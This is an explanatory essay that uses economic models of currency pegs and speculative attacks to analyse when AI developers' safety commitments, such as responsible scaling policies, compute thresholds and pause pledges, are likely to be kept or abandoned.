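# When announced AI safety commitments survive pressure to abandon them

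## Currency pegs and AI safety commitments

A currency peg is a government's public promise to keep its currency at a fixed rate against another currency, such as the US dollar. Pegs make trade and borrowing more predictable, and some governments adopt one to convince people that inflation will stay low. Many pegs have ended abruptly, sometimes after officials had spent months assuring the public that the peg would stay. Economists have been modelling these breaks since the 1970s.

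AI safety commitments are much newer than currency pegs. They are public promises, by the companies that build AI or the governments that regulate them, to take precautions or hold back as the technology becomes more dangerous. Such a promise is usually easy to keep at first and may become much harder to keep later. People who rely on it have to guess whether it will be kept then, as people who hold a pegged currency do with the peg.

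### How a peg works and how it fails

Suppose a small country fixes its currency, the crown, at ten to the dollar. Its central bank lets anyone exchange crowns for dollars, or dollars for crowns, at that rate. The bank can print crowns but not dollars, so it keeps reserves of foreign money, say $10 billion. In an ordinary month, importers want about as many dollars as exporters bring in, so the reserves hardly change. When more people want dollars than crowns, the bank makes up the difference from its reserves, which keeps the crown from falling.

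Now suppose the government starts printing crowns to cover a budget deficit, and the reserves shrink by $200 million a month. At that rate they would last 50 months. But a trader who expects a devaluation (an official cut in the currency's value, here from 10 to 12.5 crowns per dollar) can borrow a billion crowns today and swap them for $100 million. After the devaluation, the trader can buy the billion crowns back for $80 million and keep $20 million minus interest. If the peg survives, the trader swaps back at the old rate and loses only the interest, $1 million for a month at 1 percent. Ignoring whatever the dollars earn, the bet is profitable on average if the chance of a devaluation that month is above roughly 5 percent. Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues (1999), in *Currency Crises*, call this kind of bet a "one-way option".

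A speculative attack happens when many people make that trade at once. Ordinary savers join in because they would rather hold dollars than a currency about to lose a fifth of its value, and they hurry because the central bank may run out of dollars. Reserves that looked sufficient to last four years can therefore be gone in days. The central bank can respond by raising interest rates. At 10 percent a month, our trader's bet pays on average only if the chance of devaluation is above about 45 percent, but every firm and household that borrows in crowns has to pay those rates too.

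Thailand's peg fell this way on 2 July 1997. Speculators had used up most of Thailand's very large reserves over a few months, and the baht quickly lost more than 20 percent of its value. Krugman and colleagues point out that the logic is circular, since investors sell because they expect a devaluation, and their selling creates much of the pressure to devalue.

A government can lose a currency peg because its reserves run out, or because it could keep defending the peg but decides that doing so is not worth it. Economists have a family of models for each case. Obstfeld and Rogoff argue in *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) that rich countries easily have the resources to beat almost any private attack, and that the trouble starts when markets doubt they will use them. Britain appears to have bought about $50 billion worth of sterling over a few days in September 1992 before giving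 up its peg.

### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a competent government whose aims never change may make a promise it can foresee wanting to break.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it says it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But everyone can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best course will be to protect them. So people build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. The prospect of a monopoly encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if the government allowed no monopoly.

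The general version has two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the benefit to society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government choosing the best plan at the start picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, beginning with ∂x₁/∂π₂, is the effect of the later policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so that term drops out. Unless the term was zero anyway, the government now prefers a different π₂ from the one it announced, which economists call time inconsistency.

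Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. A government wants the public to expect stable prices so that it can surprise them with a little inflation, which lowers unemployment for a while. The public anticipates the surprise, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One way for a government to commit to low inflation is to peg to a steadier currency. *When pegging ties your hands* (2016), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, adds that a central bank more tempted to inflate has more to gain from the peg and so may be less likely to abandon it under speculative attack, which is the reverse of what traditional crisis models imply.

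The reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A developer that promises to stop at some dangerous capability gets part of the benefit early, as safety-minded people take jobs there and other companies copy the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic, the AI company he runs, because it was known for some responsible practice. By the time the capability appears, those people have already joined, and the developer would lose revenue and market position by stopping. But it can still lose some of the early benefit if it doesn't stop, because staff can resign. Those resignations are part of the exit cost, meaning whatever the developer loses by breaking its promise.

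Some promises also go bad because the promisor learns something new that shows the promise was a mistake. This is more innocent than time inconsistency, but outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, because a company that merely finds its promise burdensome has a strong incentive to cite new facts.

### Three kinds of AI commitment

A compute threshold is a rule that applies once training a model uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties in testing, incident reporting and security.

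A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published rule tying safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Anthropic published the first version of its policy (the RSP) in September 2023, with a series of ascending safety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026.

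Pledges to pause or slow down are the loosest kind. A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or deployment, outright or under some condition, while a pacing pledge is a promise to advance more slowly than the developer could. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 30 November 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, calls this approach pacing, and he rejects stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

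All three can take the same form. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, called it "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it needs time to arrange them. His example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

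If-then commitments appealed to Karnofsky partly for political reasons. People who thought the capability was imminent could expect real protections soon, while people who thought it was decades away would be agreeing to little beyond some testing. Anthropic (2026) describes its original RSP in the same if-then terms. A compute threshold fits this form easily, with a number in place of the capability. Anthropic's delay also fits, at least in part, because the company will wait longer if its security and alignment work still falls short in January, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

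A central bank has to honour its pegged rate every working day, and observers can watch it do so. An if-then commitment, by contrast, may require almost nothing of the developer until its condition is met, so years of apparent compliance may reveal little about what the developer will do then.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Currency peg | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | A fixed exchange rate | A compute threshold, a responsible scaling policy, or a pledge to pause or slow down |
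| What keeping it uses up | Reserves of foreign money | Lead over rivals, money, staff, political support |
| Who applies pressure | Speculators, and savers who follow them | Rivals, investors, customers, employees, governments |
| How the pressure works | Mass sales of the currency | Rival releases, lost contracts, resignations, political demands |
| How the promise ends | Devaluation, or letting the currency float | Formal withdrawal |
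| How it loosens without ending | A wider band around the official rate | Quiet amendment |

The analogy is weakest in the second row. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, and a pause uses up that lead much as a central bank spends dollars. The lead is small compared with a delay of at least six weeks: 爱范儿 reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. Safety work also takes staff, and Anthropic planned to move more than 100 technical employees to it from capabilities work. But a central bank can borrow reserves, as Britain was entitled to do from Germany in 1992, while a developer can't borrow lead time. The closest equivalent would be a rival agreeing to slow down at the same time, which would have a similar effect.

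Political support can also decline. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists pushback from President Trump, competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a remark from the US Treasury: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Where the match fails

Applying currency models to AI safety commitments is an argument by analogy, because economists built and tested these models on exchange rates. A pattern among pegs can suggest what to look for in an AI company's conduct, but it is not evidence about that conduct, and the comparison is weak in several places.

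The most serious difference between a currency peg and an AI safety commitment is who gains when it is broken. In 1992 George Soros arranged credit lines of roughly $15 billion to bet against sterling, so he profited from the pound's fall. An AI company's rivals usually gain when the company keeps its commitment. If Anthropic keeps a promise to slow down, its rivals catch up, so they would presumably like it to continue. They have no reason to organise an attack, but they put pressure on the commitment by carrying on with their own work. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, in which everyone would be better off if all companies were careful, but each company gains by cutting corners while the others hold back.

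Customers don't fit the speculator's role neatly either. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of slowing down unsettled some buyers. A customer who leaves for fear of falling behind does so because the developer might keep its promise, whereas a saver sells a currency because the government might break its promise. Employees may push for restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They added that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

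Markets also put a price on the risk that a peg will break, but not on the risk that a developer will abandon its scaling policy. If investors think there is a 10 percent chance that a currency will lose a fifth of its value within the year, they will want about 2 percentage points of extra interest to hold it, so the interest gap is a public measure of their doubts. The lack of such a measure for AI pledges matters less than it first appears, because interest gaps have been a poor early warning. Krugman and colleagues note that the gaps in the European crisis began to widen only in August 1992, a month before the break, and that investors in Mexico and Argentina also ignored published warnings until very late.

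A broken currency peg is usually easier to recognize than a broken AI safety commitment. When a central bank stops selling dollars at the official rate, traders find out within minutes. AI companies sometimes withdraw a promise openly. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but according to Wildeford, it later removed the commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. A company can also reword a policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic has published several of them with the changes marked. Readers still have to judge whether a given edit fixes the policy or weakens the commitment. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever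 it likes. Another replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically.

Governments have also loosened currency pegs without formally abandoning them. In 1993 the members of Europe's exchange rate system widened its permitted bands, which let the French franc weaken while France stayed in the system. Unlike a vague safety commitment, a band has a width in percentage points, so anyone could measure how much the promise had loosened.

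A country can benefit from leaving a peg. Unemployment in Britain fell quickly after 1992 without a corresponding rise in inflation, and Krugman and colleagues find that the European countries driven off their pegs did better by almost any measure than those that held on. Mexico did badly, with the peso losing half its value, interest rates peaking above 80 percent, and output falling by 7 percent in a year. In both cases, most of the consequences fell on the country whose government had made the promise. A company that drops a safety commitment may keep the revenue while outsiders bear the risk, so how well it does afterwards is weak evidence of whether it was right to do so. A developer can answer that outsiders are safer if a careful company stays in front, but the history of exchange rates cannot show whether that is true.

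A broken AI safety commitment may also be harder to recover from than a broken peg. Mexico was growing again by 1996 and repaid its emergency loan early. Wildeford points out that a Pennsylvania dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to the state's first dam safety law, but that a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody to write the next law.

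## Commitments that run out of resources

A government can be sincere about keeping its currency peg and still lose it because it runs out of foreign reserves. *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) set out the original first-generation model, in which a peg collapses because another policy steadily drains the reserves. The model explains the timing of the speculative attack, which generally comes well before the drain alone would have emptied the reserves.

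### Gold in a government vault

The idea came from Salant and Henderson (1978), who studied what happens when a government fixes the price of something that people use up, in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*. Dentists and electronics makers consume gold, and nobody can create more of it. Gold pays no interest, so investors hold it only if they expect its price to rise about as fast as money in the bank would grow. In the simplest free market, the price therefore rises at the rate of interest until it is so high that nobody wants to buy any more gold.

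Now a government with a large stock offers to buy and sell gold at a fixed price. Investors can no longer gain by holding gold, so they sell theirs to the government. For a while only the government supplies the dentists, and its stock shrinks. Eventually the stock is small enough that private owners could sell it gradually at a price that started at the official level and rose at the rate of interest. At that point gold is worth holding again, and investors buy everything the government has left. If the stock is already that small when the government announces its policy, they buy it all immediately.

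Salant and Henderson concluded that any attempt to hold down the price of an exhaustible resource with a stockpile must end this way, including plans at the time to stabilize metal prices. Krugman and colleagues recall that a wave of speculative buying had already shut the open gold market at the end of the 1960s. There is also some evidence that gold investors acted on what they expected governments to do. The price fell sharply in August 1972 and July 1973 on reports that governments might sell gold, although no official sales followed.

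### Working out the date

A central bank that pegs its currency is in much the same position, with dollars in place of gold. In Krugman's model, the reserves drain because the government keeps printing money to cover its deficit. Robert Flood and Peter Garber refined the model in 1984, and Flood, Garber and Scott (1982), in *Two Notes on Indeterminacy Problems*, give a version simple enough to solve by hand.

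Let S be the price of a dollar in crowns, so that a higher S means a weaker crown. The amount of money people want to hold is

M = βS − α(dS/dt)

where β and α are positive constants. A weaker crown raises prices, so people need more crowns for their shopping. They want fewer crowns when the crown is losing value, which is the second term. The supply of money is

M = R + D

where R is the central bank's reserves, valued in crowns at the pegged rate, and D is domestic credit, roughly the money the bank has created by lending at home. Credit grows by μ a month.

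While the peg holds at a rate S̄, dS/dt is zero, so people want exactly βS̄ crowns. They don't want the extra μ crowns that the government prints each month, and they swap them for dollars at the central bank. Reserves therefore fall by μ a month:

R(t) = R₀ − μt

The next step is to find the exchange rate that would rule if the peg had just collapsed and the reserves were gone. Economists call this the shadow rate. With no reserves, M equals D, which goes on growing by μ a month. If the exchange rate rises in step with money, then dS/dt = μ/β, and putting this into the first equation gives

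shadow rate = D/β + αμ/β²

The shadow rate starts below the peg and rises as credit grows. Speculators who bought all the reserves while it was still below the peg would lose money, because their dollars would be worth less than they had paid. If they waited until it was above the peg, the price of a dollar would jump on the day of the collapse, and anyone who had bought the day before would make a certain profit. Everyone would therefore try to buy a day earlier, and then a day earlier than that. The rush settles on the moment when the shadow rate equals the peg and there is no jump left to profit from. Since the pegged rate S̄ equals (R + D)/β, that moment comes when

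(R + D)/β = D/β + αμ/β², or R = αμ/β

This is the amount the central bank loses at once. Reserves take R₀/μ − α/β months to fall to it, so the date of the collapse is

T = R₀/μ − α/β

The country with the crown has reserves of $10 billion, worth 100 billion crowns at ten to the dollar. In this example, domestic credit also starts at 100 billion crowns, and the government now prints 5 billion a month. α/β is 8 months, which means people hold 8 percent fewer crowns for each 1 percent a month they expect the crown to fall. Without speculators, the reserves would last 20 months. With speculators, the peg falls in month 12, when the central bank still has dollars worth 40 billion crowns.

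| Month | Reserves left (billions of crowns) | Crowns per dollar if the peg ended then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7 |
| 6 | 70 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 40 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 |

If speculators had broken the peg in month 6, they would have paid 10 crowns for each dollar and found it worth only 8.5. If the peg lasted until month 20, the dollar would suddenly jump from 10 crowns to 12, and anyone who foresaw this would sell their crowns earlier. In month 12 the crown begins to fall by 2.5 percent a month, so people want to hold 20 percent less than the 200 billion crowns they have. They exchange the other 40 billion for the last of the dollar reserves. Those reserves would have covered another eight months of ordinary losses, so a government can honestly believe it has time.

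Doubling the reserves to 200 billion or halving the monthly drain would postpone the collapse from month 12 to month 32. Halving the drain would also reduce the final run from 40 billion to 20 billion. Only a drain of zero would remove the collapse date. Flood and colleagues show that even with no drain, a peg can fall to an attack based only on shared belief, which is a different problem from running out of reserves.

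### How far to trust the date

Krugman and colleagues criticize the model for having the government print money regardless of what is happening abroad, while the central bank does nothing but sell dollars until it has none. Real governments can cut their deficits, and real central banks can raise interest rates.

The formula also has a more technical problem, because it relies on the attack shrinking the money supply, by 40 billion crowns in the example. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995) objected in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* that central banks usually prevent this by creating new money to replace what investors hand in. They had in mind the collapse of the Mexican peso in December 1994. If the crown's central bank did the same, the dollar would cost 12 crowns after an attack on any date, including the first. Speculators could always profit, and no government with growing credit could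 hold a peg for even a day. Many such governments have held pegs for years, so the formula is a poor guide to actual dates.

The model's basic conflict is more believable than the date it predicts. Krugman and colleagues defend the assumption of money printing as a stand-in for the many ways a government's other policies can contradict its peg. A peg that depends on shrinking reserves will end unless something stops the decline, and people who can see this have a reason to act early.

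### Borrowed time

Currency reserves differ from gold in that a government short of dollars can borrow some. In *Speculative Attack and the External Constraint in a Maximizing Model* (1984), Obstfeld found that reserves could become infinitely negative in an idealized world where the government could tax all private income without distorting anything. But a real government has to pay interest on what it borrows, and its power to tax is limited.

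Buiter (1986), in *Borrowing to Defend the Exchange Rate*, worked out how a single large loan changes the date of an attack. The loan raises reserves at once, but the interest adds to the deficit, so reserves drain faster. Suppose the government with the crown borrows 50 billion crowns' worth of dollars at 6 percent a month. The interest of 3 billion a month raises the drain from 5 billion to 8 billion. If the government borrows at the very start, the peg falls after 10.75 months, more than a month sooner than without the loan. If it waits until month 11, the peg lasts until almost month 15. In both cases, the final run takes 64 billion instead of 40 billion.

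In a version of the model with random shocks, Buiter found that borrowing makes an early collapse less likely and a late one more likely. Under mild conditions, it delays the collapse on average. He advises a government heading for an unwanted devaluation not to borrow too soon, and to use the extra time to cut the deficit. He applied the same reasoning to the US Treasury's foreign loan of 1895, which replenished the country's gold reserve. Other economists had calculated that the loan made a collapse of the gold standard less likely at every date. Buiter replied that this was true only if the government also reduced its deficit enough to cover the interest.

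### A developer's lead as its reserve

An AI developer gradually loses its lead if it keeps a safety promise that slows it down while its rivals carry on as before. Let L₀ be its initial lead in months, and let c be the number of months of lead it loses each month. During a full pause, c is 1 because the developer makes no progress while its rivals advance. Under a pacing pledge that halves its speed, c is 0.5. The lead is gone after L₀/c months.

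A developer that doesn't want to fall behind can't wait that long. Building a new model takes months, so a company that resumed full speed on the day a rival drew level would spend those months in second place. If its renewed effort takes h months to show results, and rivals keep gaining at the same rate until then, it has to drop the promise at

T = L₀/c − h

This has the same form as the formula for the peg, with the developer's own delay in place of α/β. The following example uses numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A developer has a 4-month lead, slows to half speed, and needs 3 months to get back up to speed. Its lead would last 8 months, but it drops the promise after 5 months, when it is still 1.5 months ahead. If it had paused completely, it would have restarted after 1 month. Outsiders might call either decision a betrayal because the company was still ahead. A government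 can similarly lose a peg while it still holds dollars.

However, speculators force a central bank to abandon its commitment early, whereas the developer looks ahead and chooses to do so. The calculation also assumes that the developer refuses to come second. A company that would accept second place could keep its promise for longer, so the end of its lead depends partly on what it is willing to bear, while a central bank with no dollars has no such choice.

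Different kinds of commitment also use up resources at different rates. An if-then commitment uses up little of a developer's lead until a model has the dangerous capability, and then the lead may start to shrink quickly. A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because it is a fixed number and developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. This resembles Salant and Henderson's side remark that inflation hastens the attack on a stockpile if the government sells at a fixed money price.

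### Who might run

A developer's promise would end as suddenly as a currency peg only if something used up the rest of the developer's lead in days or weeks. Employees, customers and investors could each use up some of that lead by leaving. In the illustration, if departures reduced the developer's lead by another half month, its promise would end in month 4 instead of month 5.

Employees who joined because of the promise are the most like savers, since they may leave if they expect the company to break it. But they have less reason to hurry, because an engineer who resigns a week after the company breaks the promise loses almost nothing by waiting, while a saver who sells crowns a day too late can lose a fifth of the money. Customers are also unlikely to leave in a rush, since they tend to switch one contract at a time.

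A sudden run seems most likely to come from investors. A developer that spends more than it earns needs to raise money periodically, and each investor has less reason to contribute if the others hold back, because a half-funded company may be unable to buy the computing power it needs. The developer could then have to give up its promise even if it is well ahead of its rivals. Currency pegs can fail in a similar way. Neumeyer and Goldstein apply this kind of model to the end of Bretton Woods, the postwar system of currencies pegged to the dollar. In their account, the system collapsed as foreign central banks accumulated dollars, because they were prepared to hold only a limited amount.

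Even a run by investors would lack the mechanism that fixes the date of a currency crisis. Krugman and colleagues explain that when a peg is certain to end and investors know it, speculators attack at the earliest date on which they could succeed, because any later date would offer a sure profit. Investors have no sure profit to gain from guessing when a developer will drop its safety policy, because selling early may avoid a loss, but the share price might also rise when the company goes back to full speed. A developer's lead also doesn't appear on a balance sheet, and published estimates of it differ. The model therefore gives a reason to expect the commitment to break before the lead is gone, but it can't be used to predict the date.

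A developer could also regain months of its lead if it found a better training method or a rival's project failed, so a shrinking lead is a less reliable sign that a commitment is about to end than a shrinking stock of gold. Recovery is easier for a developer that has agreed only to withhold a model from release, because it can continue its research. One that has stopped training has given up much of the work that would rebuild its lead.

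### What would stop the drain

The government that pegged the crown could save the peg by balancing its budget. A developer has no equivalent remedy fully under its control, because its lead shrinks as other companies advance. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The currency model describes a government whose own policies contradict each other, while a developer may have done nothing inconsistent except make a promise that its rivals did not.

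A one-time increase in the developer's lead only postpones the date when it can no longer keep its promise. In the illustration, an extra month of lead lets the developer keep its promise for two months longer. New funding may help less if investors expect faster growth in return, because the developer would then face more pressure later, like a government with interest to pay. Anthropic's postponed training run also gives the company time, and by Buiter's reasoning the value of that time depends on how the company uses it. For example, finishing the safety work would shorten the delay that its promise requires.

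Reducing the monthly loss has a larger effect. If the developer found safeguards that slowed its work by a quarter instead of a half, it could keep its promise for 13 months instead of 5. If its rivals slowed down as much as it did, c would be zero and keeping the promise would not use up its lead.

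## Commitments that can be kept but cost too much

A government can give up a currency peg while it still has plenty of reserves. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, accepts that models based on shrinking reserves describe Britain and Italy in 1992 very poorly. Those governments were weighing unemployment, interest rates and an overvalued currency against the consequences of breaking their word, and speculators had to guess whether they wanted to keep the peg as well as whether they could afford to.

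Economists call models of this choice second-generation models. Maurice Obstfeld developed the standard one from 1994 onward. The version in his 1995 paper, *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, shows how high unemployment can lead a government to abandon a currency peg.

### A government that wants more jobs

Suppose the country with the crown now has a balanced budget and all the dollars it needs, but too many people are out of work. Each year unions and employers agree on wages, and then the government decides whether to devalue. A devaluation makes the country's goods cheaper abroad, so its firms sell more and hire more people. But if the unions expected the devaluation, they have already won higher wages to cover more expensive imports, and the firms gain nothing.

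Output is

y = ȳ + a(e − E) − u

where ȳ is the normal level of output, e is the size of the devaluation, and E is the devaluation that people expected when they set wages. The constant a measures how strongly output responds to a surprise, and u is a piece of bad luck that arrives after the wage deals, such as a slump in export markets. The government wants to minimize

(y − y\*)² + be² + C

Here y\* is the output it wants, b measures how much it dislikes the inflation that a devaluation brings, and C is the exit cost, which it incurs only if it moves the peg. The gap between desired and normal output is k = y\* − ȳ.

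If the government keeps the peg, e is zero and output falls short of the target by k + u + aE. Call this shortfall z. The government's loss is then z². If it leaves the peg, it can choose any devaluation it likes, and the best choice is

e = az/(a² + b)

This leaves it with a loss of bz²/(a² + b) + C. Comparing the two losses shows that the government leaves when

a²(k + u + aE)²/(a² + b) > C

The left side is the benefit of leaving. It grows with the square of the shortfall, so a government that misses its target by twice as much gains four times as much by leaving. The fraction a²/(a² + b) is the share of the loss that a devaluation can remove. It is large if exports respond strongly and small if the government hates inflation.

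A higher expected devaluation E, like bad luck, makes it more harmful not to devalue. When unions have won higher wages to allow for a devaluation that never comes, firms have to pay those wages at the old exchange rate, and they lay people off.

### When either outcome is possible

Take a = b = k = 1 and u = 0. If people expect the peg to hold, E is 0 and the benefit of leaving is 0.5. The government keeps the peg if its exit cost is higher than 0.5.

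If people expect the peg to fall, they also have to guess by how much. The government's best devaluation is now (1 + E)/2, so the only guess that turns out right is E = 1. The shortfall doubles to 2 and the benefit of leaving is 2, so the government leaves if its exit cost is below 2. A government with an exit cost between 0.5 and 2 therefore keeps the peg if people expect it to hold and drops it if they expect it to fall.

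An exit cost of 1 gives the government these losses:

| What people expected | Loss if it keeps the peg | Loss if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The peg will hold | 1 | 1.5 |
| The peg will fall | 4 | 3 |

A distrusted government devalues and accepts the loss of 3, three times what it would have suffered if people had trusted it. Devaluing doesn't create more jobs, because wages have already risen to match it and output stays at its normal level. The government devalues only to avoid the recession that standing firm would have caused.

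In *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, Angeletos (2013) teaches the same model without the bad luck and also concludes that both outcomes are possible if the exit cost is not too high. The model does not explain which one will happen, and economists disagree about how much circumstances determine this.

A bad shock can break a currency peg even when people trust it. With an exit cost of 1, this takes a shock (u) of about 0.41. If people have already prepared for a devaluation, the peg survives only with a favorable shock of about 0.59 or more.

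Both limits depend heavily on k. If k doubles, they rise from 0.5 and 2 to 2 and 8, so a government that was safe with an exit cost of 3 becomes vulnerable. Such a rise in k can happen without any dramatic event. Krugman points out that even a constant unemployment rate can do more damage over time, because families use up their savings and people who have been out of work for years become harder to employ.

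He adds that a peg is safe from this kind of crisis if leaving it would be very damaging and the official rate is close to the one the government would choose anyway. Similarly, a developer can make a safety promise easier to keep by promising little more than it would have done anyway, but then the promise changes little about what the developer does. Anthropic aimed for a middle course in its revised policy, describing the commitments as "difficult but still achievable".

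### Translating the terms

| Term | Government with a peg | AI developer | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Jobs it wants beyond the normal level | Competitive gap: ground it loses to rivals by keeping its promise | Investment and growth that it thinks the rule costs |
| u | A slump in exports | A rival's release, a fall in funding | A foreign rival's release, a recession |
| E | Wage rises that allow for a devaluation | Others' preparations for a broken promise | Companies' preparations for a weaker rule |
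| e | Size of the devaluation | How far it loosens the promise | How far it raises a threshold or narrows a rule |
| b | Dislike of inflation | Accidents and lawsuits that become likelier as it loosens | Accidents that voters would blame on it |
| C | Damage to its reputation | Resignations, lost trust, legal trouble | Lost trust, the effort of changing a law |

The competitive gap applies well to AI safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. In the model, k rises for those other laboratories.

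Expectations carry over less well. In Obstfeld's formal model, as Krugman notes, only the expectations already built into wages matter, and fears about next year have no effect. The AI equivalent would be something others have already done, beyond voicing pessimism, because they thought the promise would be broken. A rival might have ordered more chips instead of slowing down too, or a government might have decided not to write the promise into law. Either would increase the disadvantage of keeping the promise or reduce the benefit.

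Some preparations change other terms of the model. If safety-minded engineers leave early because they expect the company to break its word, they cannot resign in protest later, so C falls. If customers who want the newest models expect the company to return to full speed soon, they have less reason to switch suppliers, so k falls. If none of these preparations had much effect on the developer, the two limits in the example would both be close to 0.5, and expectations would hardly matter. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect, so the range in which expectations decide whether a safety promise is kept may be much narrower than for a peg.

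The exit cost in the model is also fixed, so a government incurs all of it even for a tiny devaluation. With a and b at 1 and an exit cost of 1, it would never devalue by less than about 0.71, because a smaller change isn't worth the damage to its reputation. A developer can often make a small change to its policy that few people notice. If each edit does almost no damage to its reputation, the developer may retreat in a series of small steps instead of breaking its commitment suddenly, as the government does in the model.

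### An exit cost that nobody can see

Angeletos says that the cost C can stand for reputation, but he leaves open how a reputation would produce it. C is also hard to observe. Krugman thinks that no one, including the government itself, can find out how much a government will bear without testing it. Argentina surprised many observers in the mid-1990s by holding its currency peg through a banking crisis and unemployment above 20 percent.

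Doubts about the exit cost hurt a promisor that intends to keep its commitment. Suppose unions think the government's exit cost is equally likely to be 0.8 or 2.5, and they expect it to leave only if the cost is 0.8. A government that left would devalue by two-thirds, so the unions set wages for an expected devaluation of one-third. The benefit of leaving is then about 0.89, so a government with the low exit cost leaves, as expected, and one with the high exit cost stays. The government that stays has a loss of about 1.78 instead of 1, because the unions could not tell which exit cost it had.

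In Krugman's version, speculators attack a currency peg because each of them hopes to make money, and the attack also reveals whether the government will give in. If it doesn't, their doubts disappear until conditions get worse. Sweden defended the krona with extremely high interest rates in September 1992, then let it float on 19 November when a new attack came. The September defence showed that Sweden would accept serious economic harm to keep the peg, but not that it would accept unlimited harm. Anthropic's postponed training run can be read in the same way, as evidence that the company will accept some delay but much weaker evidence about whether it would accept a year.

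When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. This suggests that the legal part of Anthropic's exit cost was close to zero.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation was larger, at least after the revision of February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that people had relied on the promise to pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples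 he had seen. If few people had made plans around the promise, Anthropic had less to lose by dropping it.

### Cannot pay, will not pay, no longer believes

A promisor may abandon a commitment because it can't keep it, because it isn't willing to accept the consequences of keeping it, or because it no longer believes the commitment is a good idea. For example, a government with a fixed exchange rate may run out of the dollars it needs to defend the rate. It may still have dollars but want lower unemployment. Or it may have enough dollars and jobs, but decide that a floating currency suits the country better. It devalues in all three cases, and may well give the same public explanation.

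An offer of help would sometimes show whether a promisor is unable to keep its promise or no longer wants to. A promisor that cannot pay should accept a loan and keep its promise, while one that has changed its mind would abandon the promise even if somebody else covered the whole cost. A developer that has really concluded that a safeguard is useless should also stop asking its rivals and the government to adopt it. A change of mind is easier to believe if the evidence for it appeared before the promise became expensive to keep. To judge whether the promisor could have kept its promise, outsiders need to know what resources it had left when it gave up, which is easier to find out about a central bank than about a private company.

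All three reasons appear in the explanations for Anthropic's February 2026 revision. The company had met its third safety level, which is mainly about chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. It warned that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for higher levels. It cited the research organization RAND, which reported that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

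Anthropic's old policy required a developer without adequate safeguards to pause. Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach the required protection in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. So Anthropic apparently could have kept its promise, but only with a very large sacrifice.

Karnofsky's own reasons combine the other two. He wants policies to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he warns that rules with large commercial costs and modest safety benefits lead to a backlash. This reasoning is close to the government's calculation in Obstfeld's model. He also writes that he doesn't think slowing down this way would be a good idea for Anthropic "on the merits". Here he is claiming that the promise itself was wrong.

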